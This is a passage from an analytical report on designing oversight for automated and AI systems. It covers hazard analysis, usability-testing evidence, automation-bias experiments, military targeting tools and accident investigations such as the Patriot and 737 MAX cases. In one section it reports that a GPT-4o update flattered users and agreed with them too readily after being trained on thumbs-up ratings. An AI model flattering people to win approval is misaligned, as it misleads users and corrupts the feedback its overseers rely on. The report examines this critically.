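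Dobbe describes the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the people affected had little say. The authorities used a risk classification system and wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud. User stories of the form "As a fraud investigator, I want..." might have led to a faster or clearer screen, but probably not to a way for families to challenge the accusation.

Hazard analysis fills these gaps by starting from the harm that people want to prevent. A hazard, in Leveson's definition, is a state of the system that will lead to an accident under the worst conditions. For the power lines, the accident might be a fire, and the hazard might be that the records show a damaged line as safe. In Leveson's method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), analysts look at each action that controls the system and ask how it could create the hazard. Applied to the reviewer's decision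 to clear a line as safe or send a crew, the questions might turn up these problems:

- **A wrong action:** the reviewer clears a damaged line.
- **A missing action:** nobody sends a crew because the classifier didn't flag the photograph and no reviewer opened it.
- **Bad timing:** the reviewer sends a crew, but only after a storm has brought the line down.
- **Stopping too soon:** the reviewer goes home halfway through a batch, and the software marks the whole batch as checked.

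Quite possibly, no reviewer has ever complained about the last problem. They may not even know it exists, since the software shows them a finished batch the next morning.

The results of a hazard analysis can go into the same list of work as the user stories. *An Exploratory Study on Applying a Scrum Development Process for Safety-Critical Systems* (Wang, Ramadani and Wagner, 2017) uses "safety stories", which are statements of what the system must achieve or avoid to keep a particular action safe. For the unfinished batch, a safety story would be "To keep clearing a line safe, the system must avoid marking a batch as checked while any photograph in it remains unopened." Like a user story, it gets an acceptance test. Given a batch with one unopened photograph, when the reviewer closes the batch, then the software keeps it on the list of unfinished work. A computer can run this test after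 every update.

Wang and colleagues tried the approach with 14 students who were building a smart home system at the University of Stuttgart. The team dealt with 3 of the 6 software hazards that the analysis found in the first three-week round of work, and with 6 of the 10 it found in the second. Some of the students considered new features more important than safety requirements, and the safety expert worked in a different room and at different times. The team then added a safety expert to the group of developers and discussed safety before each round's main planning meeting. The study shows that a small team can fit hazard analysis into short rounds of development, but the hazard counts don't measure how safe the finished product was.

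Analysts can overlook things that are obvious to anyone who does the job, so they need operators' help. Dobbe points out that operators often depart from the official procedure for good reasons, such as a lack of time or a better understanding of the work. An analyst who reads only the manual might assume that reviewers open every photograph at full size, and so never ask what happens when reviewers judge one from a brightened thumbnail.

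## Does redesign driven by user feedback reduce interface problems?

Repeatedly testing and revising ordinary software usually makes it faster and easier to use. There is much less evidence that this helps people catch an AI system's mistakes, mostly because few developers have measured whether it does. Designers learn more from watching people use an interface than from asking whether they like it.

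### Results from ordinary software

*Iterative user-interface design* (Nielsen, 1993) reports some of the best-known figures, from four projects in which designers tested an interface, revised it and tested it again. The median improvement in overall usability was 165% from the first version to the last, and 38% per round. These gains are large, but four projects is a small sample. A single figure for overall usability also can't show whether users made fewer serious mistakes or just worked faster.

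In another study from 1993, Skip Bailey had eight people each build a piece of software and improve it over three or four rounds. According to Human Factors International, a usability consultancy, the builders made their changes after watching videotapes of three people trying to use the software. *The Value of Iterative Design* (Bob Bailey, 2005) reports that by the end, users completed 16% more tasks and their performance times improved by 26%.

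Average gains like these can occur even when many repairs fail. Human Factors International also describes a 2001 study by Tan and colleagues, in which 15 people tried a preliminary version of a commercial website and ran into 49 problems. The researchers tried to fix all of them, and 20 people then did the same tasks 28% faster. But about 45% of the original problems (roughly 22) turned up again and the fixes created nine new ones, leaving about 31 problems, 37% fewer than before. Without the second test, the researchers could easily have thought they had fixed all 49.

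The consultancy estimates that removing 95% of the problems would take at least six tests and 105 participants if every round went equally well. This may be optimistic, because the problems that remain after several rounds are probably the hardest to notice or fix.

Bob Bailey describes two more redesigns with before-and-after tests. On a Fidelity Investments website, the share of tasks that users completed correctly rose from 67% to 87%. On FirstGov, the American government's search site, it rose from 65% to 73%. In the first FirstGov test, twelve people did ten tasks each. If the second test was about the same size, the gain is roughly ten tasks in 120 and could be due to chance. Published cases may also be unusually successful, since companies have little reason to publicise a redesign that achieved nothing. *Conducting Iterative Usability Testing on a Web Site*, a case study of a US Census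 Bureau website, notes that few peer-reviewed studies had demonstrated the value of iterative usability testing.

Writing in 2005, Bailey added that there was no evidence that revising a system only in response to users' comments improves their performance or satisfaction. A lack of studies doesn't prove that comments are useless, but the improvements he describes all came from projects in which people attempted real tasks and designers also tested the revised version.

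### Fixing problems between one test user and the next

Teams often test a group of users and then revise the interface. Medlock, Wixon and colleagues (2002), in *Using the RITE method to improve products*, describe a faster method, in which designers may change the interface after watching a single person. Before testing begins, the team agrees on the tasks that every user must be able to do. After each session, it sorts the problems it saw into four kinds:

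- **The cause and a quick solution are obvious:** the team fixes the problem before the next user arrives.
- **The cause and solution are obvious, but the solution takes longer:** the team starts work and tests the new version when it is ready.
- **The cause isn't obvious:** the team watches more users first.
- **The test itself may be to blame, for example because of its script:** the team again watches more users.

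The people who can approve changes take part in the sessions, and developers set aside time to make those changes. This avoids a common problem, where a usability report arrives after the important decisions have been made and nobody acts on it.

Microsoft used the method on the tutorial for the strategy game *Age of Empires II*, with 16 people who had never played that kind of game. The first person got an instruction to gather wood when there were no trees on the screen, and was confused for a long time. The team added some trees and taught players how to find more. None of the other 15 people had the same problem. In all, the team found 31 problems and fixed 30 of them, changing the tutorial six times.

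Some of the fixes failed. The tutorial told players to "Train 5 Swordsmen", so people sent their villagers to the barracks for training. Swordsmen were a separate unit that players had to create from resources such as food and gold. The interface used both "train" and "create", and after six of eight people failed, the team decided that this inconsistency was the cause and used "train" everywhere. The next person made the same mistake, so the team changed the word to "create", and the next seven people had no trouble. Overall, 6 of the 36 fixes (17%) were second attempts.

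The last six people didn't run into any of the problems that the team had fixed. Medlock and colleagues calculate that the team was therefore at least 88% likely to have fixed them all, if each would otherwise affect 30% of users. This is too optimistic, because 88% is the chance that at least one of six people would run into a single problem that still affected 30% of users. The team had fixed 30 problems, and the chance of missing at least one grows with the number that remain. Even if none of six people run into a particular problem, it could still affect up to 39% of users, at the usual 95% confidence level.

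The game sold well and its tutorial won an award, though many other things could explain both. The stronger evidence is that the team saw specific mistakes disappear soon after specific changes. The method works best for problems like the missing trees, which are easy to see and fix.

### How many test users does it take to find a problem?

If each user has a probability p of running into a problem, the chance that at least one of n users does so is

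1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The second part, (1 − p)ⁿ, is the chance that all n users miss the problem. If a problem affects 31% of users, the chance that five users all miss it is 0.69⁵, or about 16%, so the test has an 84% chance of revealing it.

| Share of users affected | Chance that 5 users reveal it | Chance that 15 users reveal it | Users needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31% | 84% | Over 99% | 9 |
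| 5% | 23% | 54% | 59 |
| 0.5% | 2% | 7% | 598 |

These figures explain why many designers are happy to test with about five people, and why that is too few when a rare problem could be dangerous. The formula doesn't account for harm. A problem that affects 5% of users could be an ugly icon or a button that shuts down the wrong machine, and a test with five users would probably miss either one.

Using an average in the formula overestimates how many problems users will find. Suppose an interface has ten problems, of which five each affect 57% of users and five each affect 5%. The average is 31%, and from that the formula predicts that five users will find about eight of the ten problems. On average they would find only about six, made up of nearly all the common problems and about one of the rare ones.

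Testing in several small rounds has one advantage that the formula leaves out. In the *Age of Empires II* tests, as the team removed early obstacles, users got further and ran into problems that nobody had reached before. But repeated rounds don't make a rare problem much easier to find. Three rounds of five users have the same 54% chance of revealing a problem that affects 5% of people as one round of 15. Medlock and colleagues warn that very small samples can miss rare but important problems, particularly where researchers must not miss an error.

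An interface problem in an AI system may appear only when the system makes a mistake. Suppose a system fails once in 200 outputs, and half of the people who see a failure miss it because of how the screen is designed. If five test users each look at 20 ordinary outputs, the chance that at least one of them will be misled is only about 22%. If the tester seeds each session with one failure, the chance rises to 97%. Reaching 97% with ordinary outputs would take about 70 users. Designers can therefore use seeded failures to find interface problems, as trainers use them to correct operators' expectations.

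### Soldiers' feedback and the Maven Smart System

The American military has used short cycles of feedback to develop the Maven Smart System, an AI system that helps soldiers choose targets. It gathers images and other sensor data, highlights possible targets for analysts to review, and sends strike requests up the chain of command. The army's 18th Airborne Corps refined the system through a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon, which started with basic simulations and ended with units firing live ammunition at practice targets.

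*Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes how soldiers' feedback reached the developers. The corps and its contractors worked in 90-day cycles of development, testing, feedback and release, timed to the exercises. Company engineers worked alongside soldiers, teaching them to use the system and noting which features the soldiers found useful or frustrating. Sometimes several companies tried different approaches to the same task. The general in command judged progress by how efficient targeting became, and didn't hold the team to a fixed development plan.

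This is fast by military standards. In an opinion piece for the Atlantic Council, a think tank, the former army software manager Hannah Hunt writes that requesting and receiving users' feedback through formal exercises can take up to 180 days. She thinks a couple of hours of a soldier's time each week would be a better source.

In one case, soldiers noticed that an algorithm performed worse when the weather changed, and they worked with the developers to improve it across different conditions. Operators also switched algorithms off when they saw accuracy fall. It is encouraging that these soldiers learned something about where the system fails and acted on it, but they could respond only to drops in accuracy that they noticed.

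The evidence about results is much weaker. Probasco writes that a targeting team of about 20 people matched the performance of one from the Iraq war that had more than 2,000 staff. She gives no source for this comparison and doesn't explain how performance was measured. Sensors and computers also improved a great deal in the years between the two teams, so the gain can't all be due to better software, let alone a better interface. She suggests that contact with soldiers "likely" led to the system's intuitive interface. Her evidence comes mainly from interviews with people involved in the project and from watching one exercise. She gives no figures on how often operators misread the screen or accepted a wrongly identified target.

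Speed is not a substitute for those figures. Army leaders hope the system will help firing units make a thousand good decisions an hour about which targets to choose or dismiss. If 20 people shared these decisions equally, each would have 72 seconds per decision. A screen that helps them work faster could also leave them less time to notice that the system has identified the wrong thing.

The system has since spread beyond the soldiers who helped shape it. All American combatant commands, which run military operations around the world, were using it by September 2026, according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*. The Pentagon was also finding uses for it in logistics and budgeting.

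Stenson (2026), in *Army's Combined Arms Command to integrate Maven C2 smart system*, reports that the army held a week of instruction for future trainers in February. As of March, it was still developing an eight-hour hands-on course for operators and planned to add Maven to officer education. The announced aim of the operator course is to help commanders make faster and better-informed decisions, and the article doesn't mention practice on the system's mistakes. An interface that suits experienced artillery soldiers may confuse a logistics officer after eight hours of training, so the developers need to test it with the new users as well.

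### User stories for an air-defence screen

*Securing the Skies* (Oo, Dove and colleagues, 2025) reports on a West Point project that changed a screen in FAAD C2 in response to users' complaints. The software combines radar data into a single picture of the sky and helps operators respond to drones, rockets and mortar rounds. The paper doesn't describe FAAD C2 as AI, but its operators, like those of some AI systems, have to decide quickly which alerts need attention.

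The researchers took 12 hours of basic operator training, spoke to operators, trainers and engineers, and then wrote ten user stories. The developer, Northrop Grumman, was already working on four, so the researchers pursued the other six. The requested changes included automatic display of details about the most dangerous aircraft, a notice when a weapon ran out of ammunition, and red notifications. Northrop Grumman built an experimental version of the software with all six changes, and the researchers tested it in a simulation.

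The new version scored 69.2 out of 100, compared with 56.5 for the old one. The score combined 16 measures, such as the time people took to decide whether to fire, the number of clicks and operator satisfaction. The researchers wrote the user stories and chose the measures and weights, so the same people decided what to change and what counted as an improvement. They don't say how many people tested the new version, so readers can't tell how much of the gain could be due to chance. They acknowledge that nobody had field-tested the full set of changes, although two were in testing at an army proving ground.

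A combined score can rise even when an important measure gets worse. Suppose operator satisfaction and correct identification of hostile aircraft each make up 10% of the total. If satisfaction rises by 40 points and correct identification falls by 10, the total rises by three points. Reporting each measure separately and setting a minimum score for the most important ones would prevent the total from hiding such a decline.

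Automatically showing details of the most dangerous aircraft also creates a new risk, because operators may come to assume that anything the software doesn't highlight is harmless. This applies both to the researchers' proposal, which would show details of anything flying towards a base above a certain speed, and to Northrop Grumman's version, which shows them for new tracks marked as hostile or suspect. The acceptance test should therefore include a slow, dangerous drone that doesn't trigger the display.

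### Changes that shift the errors

Two experiments measured how often people go along with an AI system's mistakes, which the military projects didn't measure. In both experiments, the researchers chose the change themselves instead of starting from users' complaints.

One experiment involved the Duolingo English Test, an online exam that can affect university admissions and visa decisions. Proctors review recordings of each exam with help from software that looks for signs of cheating. One kind of alert warns that a test taker's typing rhythm suggests they are copying a text. *Build AI Systems for Discernment, Not Approval* (Lee, 2026) describes how researchers added false alerts of this kind to old recordings of honest test takers and mixed the recordings into the proctors' ordinary work. The proctors usually scored above 90% on Duolingo's accuracy checks, but they accepted half of the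 false alerts.

Duolingo then revised the proctors' written guidelines to say that an alert was only preliminary and to require independent evidence from the video before a proctor upheld it. After the change, proctors rejected 71% of false alerts, up from 50%. The software's screen stayed the same, so unclear guidelines had probably caused some of the errors that a team might have blamed on the interface.

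Proctors also rejected 13% of genuine alerts, up from 9% under the old guidelines. If both changes are real, whether proctors make fewer mistakes overall depends on how many alerts are genuine. If 50 out of 100 alerts were genuine, the new guidelines would prevent about ten false accusations and let two more cheats through. If more than 84 were genuine, the guidelines would cause more mistakes than they prevented, although Duolingo might still prefer them because a false accusation can do so much harm. The researchers ran the two studies one after the other and didn't randomly assign proctors to the old or new guidelines, so something else that changed in between may have contributed to the differences.

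The second experiment tested whether it helps to hide an AI's predictions when they are likely to mislead people. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, asked 259 American clinicians to treat patients described in written cases. All the patients had acute respiratory failure, which has three common causes. These can occur together, and each has its own treatment. An AI gave each cause a score from 0 to 100.

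Clinicians judged three cases without the AI and then six with it. One group saw all of its predictions. For the other group, the system hid every wrong prediction and displayed the message "the model defers to you". The researchers used the correct diagnoses to identify the wrong predictions. They also hid a few right ones, which made up about 11% of all hidden predictions. A real system wouldn't have the correct diagnoses and would have to hide uncertain predictions instead, so the experiment tests how clinicians respond when the hiding works almost perfectly.

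These were the results for the predictions that the system would hide:

| | No AI | Predictions shown | Predictions hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Treated when treatment wasn't needed | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Not treated when treatment was needed | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Hiding the predictions removed almost all the extra unnecessary treatment but did not reduce missed treatment. Clinicians who saw the message failed to give a needed treatment 42% of the time, compared with 31% without AI. A team that checked only for unnecessary treatment would have considered the change a complete success. Jabbour and colleagues point out that missed treatment may do more harm than unnecessary treatment in these patients.

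Clinicians may have taken the message to mean that the AI saw no sign of the disease. They had ticked a box confirming that it didn't mean this, so a one-off explanation evidently isn't always enough. They may also have paid more attention to the causes that still had a score beside them. Missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used a decision-support tool at work, compared with 2 points among those who had. This suggests that training could help, but the two groups also differed in age, sex and profession, and the researchers didn't test whether the gap between the two increases could be due to chance.

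Everyone worked without the AI first, so tiredness might explain some of the later mistakes. It doesn't easily explain why clinicians who saw the message missed more treatments but gave almost no additional unnecessary ones. The next version of the screen could require clinicians to answer yes or no for every disease that the AI skips, though that would need its own test.

### Mistakes that nobody reports

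Users can't report errors they don't notice, so the number of complaints is a poor guide to which problem is worst. Suppose software that brightens night photographs leads reviewers to accept 40 wrong labels a month, and they later notice one in 20. A slow menu also annoys them 30 times a month. If they report everything they notice, the designers receive 2 reports about the photographs and 30 about the menu.

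Complaints can also fall when a redesign makes errors harder to notice. If it removes the classifier's confidence score, reviewers may unknowingly accept more wrong labels and complain less. In a study that Lee describes, people who consulted a faulty AI assistant on reasoning questions accepted its wrong answers about 80% of the time, and they would have had no reason to report those answers.

Software can also misinterpret user feedback. In another example from Lee, the exam software detects headphones and asks the proctor whether to flag the session. If the object is a hearing aid, the proctor answers no, because the test taker is allowed to wear it. The software might then record that the detector was wrong, although the detector had correctly spotted something that looks like headphones. The software avoids this error if it asks separately whether the detection was correct and whether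 there was a violation.

Approval can be just as misleading. When a user accepts a suggestion and then deletes it, a log that covers only the first click records a success. Lee recommends recording the difference between what the AI proposed and what the user kept, but this doesn't detect wrong answers that users keep because they look right.

### When users prefer the worse design

People may dislike a feature because it makes them think. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested interfaces that interrupt the habit of accepting an AI's answer, for example by asking users to decide for themselves before they see it. In an experiment with 199 people, these designs reduced over-reliance more than showing the AI's answer with an explanation did. But participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance the most.

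A team that removed the least popular feature after every round of testing would probably remove this protection early. Satisfaction would then rise, and the team might never find out that people were accepting more wrong answers. Users' dislike still matters, though, because people who resent an extra step may find a way round it, such as typing anything to see the AI's answer. Requiring the step only for decisions with serious consequences is a sensible compromise, and Lee recommends matching friction to the stakes.

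Approval has a more direct effect when developers use it to train the AI. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because the updated model flattered people and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI later explained that the update had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company thought that this and other changes had weakened the main training signal, which had been keeping flattery in check.

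The people who tried the update before its release generally liked it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and gave more weight to the favourable results. A thumbs-up records that someone liked an answer, which is useful for choosing a tone of voice but much less useful for finding out whether the answer was right, since people may be happy with bad advice.

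### Checking whether a redesign worked

Planted test cases are the most direct way to find errors that users miss. The designers know the right answer, so they can count how many people accept a wrong output without waiting for complaints. Duolingo's false alerts revealed a weakness that its routine accuracy checks had missed. Planted cases have to look like ordinary work, because people who recognise them will be careful only with those. The test should also include genuine cases, as training should.

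Five users may be enough to discover that a screen is confusing, but measuring whether a redesign has made people slightly better at catching mistakes takes many more cases. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 71% in the share of false alerts that proctors reject, a team needs about 85 false alerts for each version. To detect a rise from 50% to 60%, it needs nearly 400 for each. It needs even more if the same few proctors judge them all, because one person's decisions tend to be similar.

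The team should also measure the harm it wants to prevent. For the clinicians, that means counting missed and unnecessary treatments separately, and following patients' health once the system is in use. For a targeting system, it means counting wrongly identified targets as well as decisions per hour. Satisfaction ratings still help designers predict which features people will try to avoid, but a good rating shouldn't make up for a rise in serious errors.

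Somebody other than the designers should choose the test cases and score the results. For the air-defence screen, trainers who didn't help write the user stories could do this, working with operators who haven't seen the new version. For a targeting system, analysts could examine a random sample of images without seeing what the software highlighted. Their answers would reveal mistakes that both the software and its operators had missed, although the analysts can be wrong too.

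As with training, the fairest way to compare the old and new versions is to randomly assign operators to one or the other over the same period. If a serious error is more common with the new version, the team can return everyone to the old one while it looks for the cause.

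## What do accidents show about training and interface design?

Researchers can't run trials in which operators' mistakes kill people, so much of the evidence about fatal mistakes comes from accident investigations. Most of the systems below follow fixed rules and aren't AI in today's sense, but their operators also had to supervise a machine that was usually right and step in when it wasn't.

### Patriot crews who learned to trust the system

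The Patriot is an American air-defence system that tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and launches missiles at those it classifies as threats. In semi-automatic mode, an operator has to approve each launch, but in automatic mode the system fires unless an operator stops it. In *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, Hawley (2007) counts 11 engagements by American Patriot units during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Nine were against Iraqi ballistic missiles. The other two destroyed a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen.

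The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) reports that, before the first of these accidents, a symbol on the crew's radar screen indicated that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, was coming straight at them. They sent an electronic IFF (identification friend or foe) challenge, which a friendly aircraft should answer automatically, and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed.

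The symbol was wrong because the Patriot's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and were so broad that a Tornado descending to land could meet them. If the crew had waited, the aircraft's path would have changed and the system would probably have reclassified it. But the Army trained crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. They had practised recognising general kinds of threat, but not false alarms or the threats specific to Iraq.

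The nine correct engagements were all against ballistic missiles, and the only "anti-radiation missile" that American crews engaged was the Tornado. One case can't establish a failure rate, but Hawley reports that an earlier series of Patriot tests had revealed problems with classification, and that this information never reached operator training. With it, trainers could have built lessons around the known problems.

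The screen may have contributed too. According to MIT Technology Review, a Patriot control station displays the computer's conclusions as icons. An icon can show a conclusion without showing how weak the evidence for it is. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the American defence secretary, found that the Patriot's displays, software and operating rules were all poorly suited to the war. The system's largely automatic approach made sense against a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq there were more than 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile.

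The Tornado's crew also had an interface problem. Their IFF had probably lost power, and some power failures didn't trigger a cockpit warning. The air force had a procedure for returning without IFF, but training in it wouldn't have helped a crew who thought their IFF was working. The British inquiry led to recommendations for a cockpit warning in every failure mode and an IFF check with controllers after take-off.

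Accounts of the accident differ on how long the Patriot crew had to decide. The British summary gives about a minute and Hawley gives less than ten seconds, though they may be timing different parts of the event. A well-trained crew could question a classification in a minute, but in ten seconds they could do little more than approve it. In that case, better software or stricter firing rules would probably help more than training.

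It is also unclear which mode the battery was in. Breaking Defense's *Artificial Stupidity* says it was in automatic mode, but the British summary says the crew launched the missile. Kahn and colleagues write that in some of the 2003 incidents, the Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and a person approved the attack. Requiring human approval gives little protection if operators have learned to approve whatever the system recommends.

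### An order with an unexpected effect

Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, explains that after the Tornado was lost, commanders put the launchers on standby so that there would be another check before anyone fired, but left the system in automatic mode. Radar interference then created a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only that the crews should prepare. Because the system was still in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. The missile's seeker found no ballistic missile and detected the F/A-18 instead.

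The new precaution had added a step without making its effect obvious to the person taking it. Hawley writes that the officer either didn't know what the order would do or didn't remember in the heat of the moment. Training could address the first possibility, perhaps by having officers give the order in each mode and watch what happens. The second calls for a change to the interface, such as a warning that readying the launchers will fire a missile at the current target.

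### What the Army changed

The Air Force then barred Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. This reduced the risk to friendly aircraft, but as Hawley points out, there is often too little time to get permission before a ballistic missile lands. The units didn't fire again during the war, so the new rule went untested.

The Army also revised the software and added a fire coordination centre to the battalion command post, so that decisions no longer depended on two people in a van with a narrow view of the battle. In a later operational test of these changes, attacks on friendly aircraft were still far too frequent, so the arrangement as a whole was still unsafe. But the crews hadn't met their training objectives before the test, so it's unclear whether the new software would have worked with better-trained crews.

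Crews now also train on situations like those of 2003 and learn how to question the system's classifications. But in 2017, Hawley still thought the training was too short, and the Army was moving people to other jobs before they became proficient. Similar mistakes still occurred in tests, especially when events departed from the script.

Hawley's review of about 20 years of Patriot assessments helps explain why the problems lasted so long. Evaluators often dismissed poor human performance as an isolated training problem to be fixed later, but these problems mostly went unfixed. They also relied heavily on questionnaires, even though operators who don't understand a new function may not realise what they are missing.

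### Correct data, misread: the USS *Vincennes*

The Navy's AEGIS system does a similar job at sea. Kahn and colleagues contrast the Army's preference for automatic operation with the Navy's preference for human decisions. Several qualified sailors usually help identify an aircraft, even when AEGIS could do so automatically. This should make a crew less likely to follow the computer blindly, but it leaves more room for human error.

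On 3 July 1988, the AEGIS cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. The crew thought the airliner was an Iranian fighter diving towards them. They were fighting Iranian boats at the time and had intelligence warning of an attack that weekend.

The official account given soon after the shootdown repeated several of the crew's mistakes. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* compares that account with the Navy's later investigation. The last row of the table below gives the crew's own report, which Snopes compares with what the consoles showed.

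| | Early reports | Later findings |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Over 500 mph | 400–475 mph |
| Altitude | 7,000–9,000 feet, diving | 10,000 feet, climbing |
| Route | Outside its usual air corridor | Inside the corridor |
| IFF signal | A military code | A code that civilian aircraft also use |

AEGIS had the right information, but its display made that information harder to use. Operators read altitude as a number, so they had to compare successive readings to tell a climb from a dive, which is much harder in a battle than in a quiet room. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*, the defence secretary said the Navy would modify the displays and give AEGIS operators psychological tests to check that they were ready for combat.

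Kahn and colleagues conclude from the accident that people can misread a system even when they have learned to be sceptical of it. This is plausible, but the training manual they quote to show scepticism dates from 1991, three years after the accident, so it is weak evidence of what the *Vincennes* crew had learned. The manual warns that IFF equipment may be faulty, but it also tells sailors to assume that a contact is an enemy if time is short and they can't get the correct reply, so doubting the equipment doesn't necessarily make people slower to shoot.

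The Iran Chamber Society's *Shooting Down Iran Air Flight 655* notes that the crew of the nearby USS *Sides* judged the same aircraft non-hostile seconds before the *Vincennes* fired, so it was possible to reach the right conclusion at the time. But the *Sides* wasn't in the gun battle, and we can't use the comparison to separate the effect of stress from differences in the crews or their equipment.

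### A broken identification system: the USS *Gettysburg*

In December 2024, another AEGIS cruiser, the USS *Gettysburg*, shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea. According to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, the ship mistook the jet for an anti-ship missile fired by Yemen's Houthi movement. Both aviators ejected safely. The ship then fired at a second jet and narrowly missed.

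According to Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), the ship's observers believed that all friendly aircraft had landed and that IFF and the data link that shares aircraft positions were working. Both systems had failed repeatedly in the preceding weeks. The jets appeared as "unknown" instead of "friendly".

An aircraft may be "unknown" because it doesn't answer, or because the ship's equipment can't process the answer. Operators need to know which, because a missing reply is evidence about the aircraft only in the first case. TWZ reports that the people on duty didn't know identification friend or foe (IFF) wasn't working. A useful acceptance test would be to switch off IFF, introduce a friendly aircraft and check that the screen shows that identification isn't available.

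The crew also had little practice with the rest of the group, as the *Gettysburg* had operated with it on only seven of the previous 45 days. One official told investigators that their joint training had moved from item to item, with no time to retry what didn't work. This is a serious weakness in an exercise meant to reveal faulty expectations.

Investigators held the commanding officer responsible for the decision to fire, but the Navy also found that the IFF problem affected other ships. It has since spent more than $55 million correcting AEGIS software and started 15 training initiatives. The short public summary in U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) attributes the accident to poor joint training, backup and cohesion, and doesn't mention the faulty equipment. Someone who read only that summary might conclude that the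 remedy was training alone.

### A function pilots didn't know about: the Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing gave the 737 MAX a control function called MCAS, which could push the aircraft's nose down automatically. Christianson, Cooke and Herdt (2023) explain in *Miscalibration of Trust in Human Machine Teaming* that the position of the new engines had changed how the aircraft handled. MCAS was meant to make it fly like an older 737 so that airlines could avoid extensive new training.

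In October 2018 and March 2019, faulty sensor readings caused MCAS to push the noses of two aircraft down repeatedly, and both crashed, killing 346 people in total. The pilots' manuals hadn't explained MCAS before the first crash, so pilots didn't know it was there and couldn't form accurate expectations of it.

Boeing had assumed that pilots would quickly recognise the problem and respond correctly. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which found that the pilots' responses didn't match this assumption. Boeing's simulator tests had reproduced the unwanted movement but not the failed sensor that caused it. In the real emergencies, that sensor also set off other warnings, including one for a stall. A seeded failure needs to include everything the operator would see and hear, or the exercise may be much easier than a real failure.

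After the first crash, Boeing sent airlines a bulletin on how to respond, and regulators ordered them to update their flight manuals. This information alone didn't make the aircraft safe. The crew in the second crash switched off the electric system that MCAS used to push the nose down, as the instructions advised, but they struggled to correct the aircraft by hand and later switched the system back on.

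Regulators grounded the 737 MAX for 20 months. Boeing changed MCAS to compare two sensors, limited how far and how often it could act, and fixed the warning that appears when the sensors disagree. American regulators also required pilots to train in a simulator before flying the aircraft again. Combining these measures seems sensible, since better software should make failures rarer and practice should help pilots handle those that remain.

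### Too many warnings: Air France 447

Air France 447 crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing 228 people, after ice blocked its speed sensors. The autopilot switched off, and the junior co-pilot kept pulling the nose up until the wings no longer produced enough lift and the aircraft stalled. The flight-control computers would normally have prevented the stall, but they had switched to a mode with less protection. Breaking Defense notes that the pilots had experienced that mode only in simulations.

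Investigators couldn't establish exactly what the pilots believed. Kahn and colleagues blame both human error and a flood of alerts that made the situation very hard to understand. The stall warning was especially confusing because it stopped when the measured speed became so low that the computer treated the readings as invalid. Lowering the nose was the right response, but it raised the speed reading and restarted the warning. A pilot who judged his actions by the warning could easily have concluded that lowering the nose caused the stall.

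The pilots were highly trained, but French investigators found that they hadn't practised flying by hand at high altitude with unreliable speed readings. Airlines later replaced the type of speed sensor involved and gave pilots more practice in manual flying and stall recovery. This practice matters more as automation improves, because pilots get fewer chances to learn these skills on ordinary flights. Even with more practice, though, pilots would find it hard to interpret a warning that stops as the danger gets worse.

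### Learning on the road: Tesla Autopilot

Tesla's Autopilot can steer and control a car's speed, but the driver must keep watching the road. Drivers don't have to take a course or pass a test to use it, and they often learn about changes from notes that come with a software update. Jon McNeill, then Tesla's president, presumably knew more about the system than most customers did, but Kahn and colleagues quote an email in which he admitted missing motorway exits while using Autopilot because he was absorbed in emails or calls.

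In 2016, Joshua Brown died when Autopilot failed to distinguish a white lorry trailer from the bright sky. Weeks earlier, he had posted a video of the system avoiding a possible collision with another lorry. That success may have led him to expect too much of the system. The car had given him several warnings to keep his hands on the wheel, but it couldn't warn him about a trailer it hadn't detected.

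The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road-safety regulator, initially found no defect in Tesla's Autopilot. But after later examining nearly 1,000 crashes, it concluded that Autopilot's design wasn't sufficient to keep drivers engaged. In at least 13 fatal crashes, drivers had apparently misused the system in ways that Tesla could have foreseen.

Tesla recalled two million vehicles in December 2023 and updated their software. The update made visual alerts more prominent, added checks when drivers switched on automatic steering, and suspended the feature for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention. It didn't include training. Kahn and colleagues also report that drivers could easily skip the written instructions and opt out of some of the new safety features.

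Better alerts could still prevent crashes, since a driver who is watching the road can avoid a white trailer without knowing why the software can't detect it. But a driver can hold the wheel, satisfy the alert and still expect the car to brake. In April 2024, NHTSA opened a new investigation into whether the recall had worked. Advertising can also shape what drivers expect before they use a system. In December 2025, California's motor vehicle department ruled that Tesla's marketing of its driver-assistance features had been misleading.

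### Touchscreen controls: the USS *John S. McCain*

In August 2017, the destroyer USS *John S. McCain* collided with a tanker near Singapore, and ten sailors died. Its crew controlled the steering and engines with touchscreens. The captain saw that the helmsman was struggling to manage both and ordered another sailor to take over the engines. During the transfer, the crew accidentally moved the steering to the other sailor's station as well. The helmsman thought the ship had lost steering.

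The crew then tried to slow down, but slowed only one of the two propellers because the controls weren't linked. This turned the ship into the tanker's path. The screens showed which station controlled the steering and how each engine was set, but nobody noticed in time.

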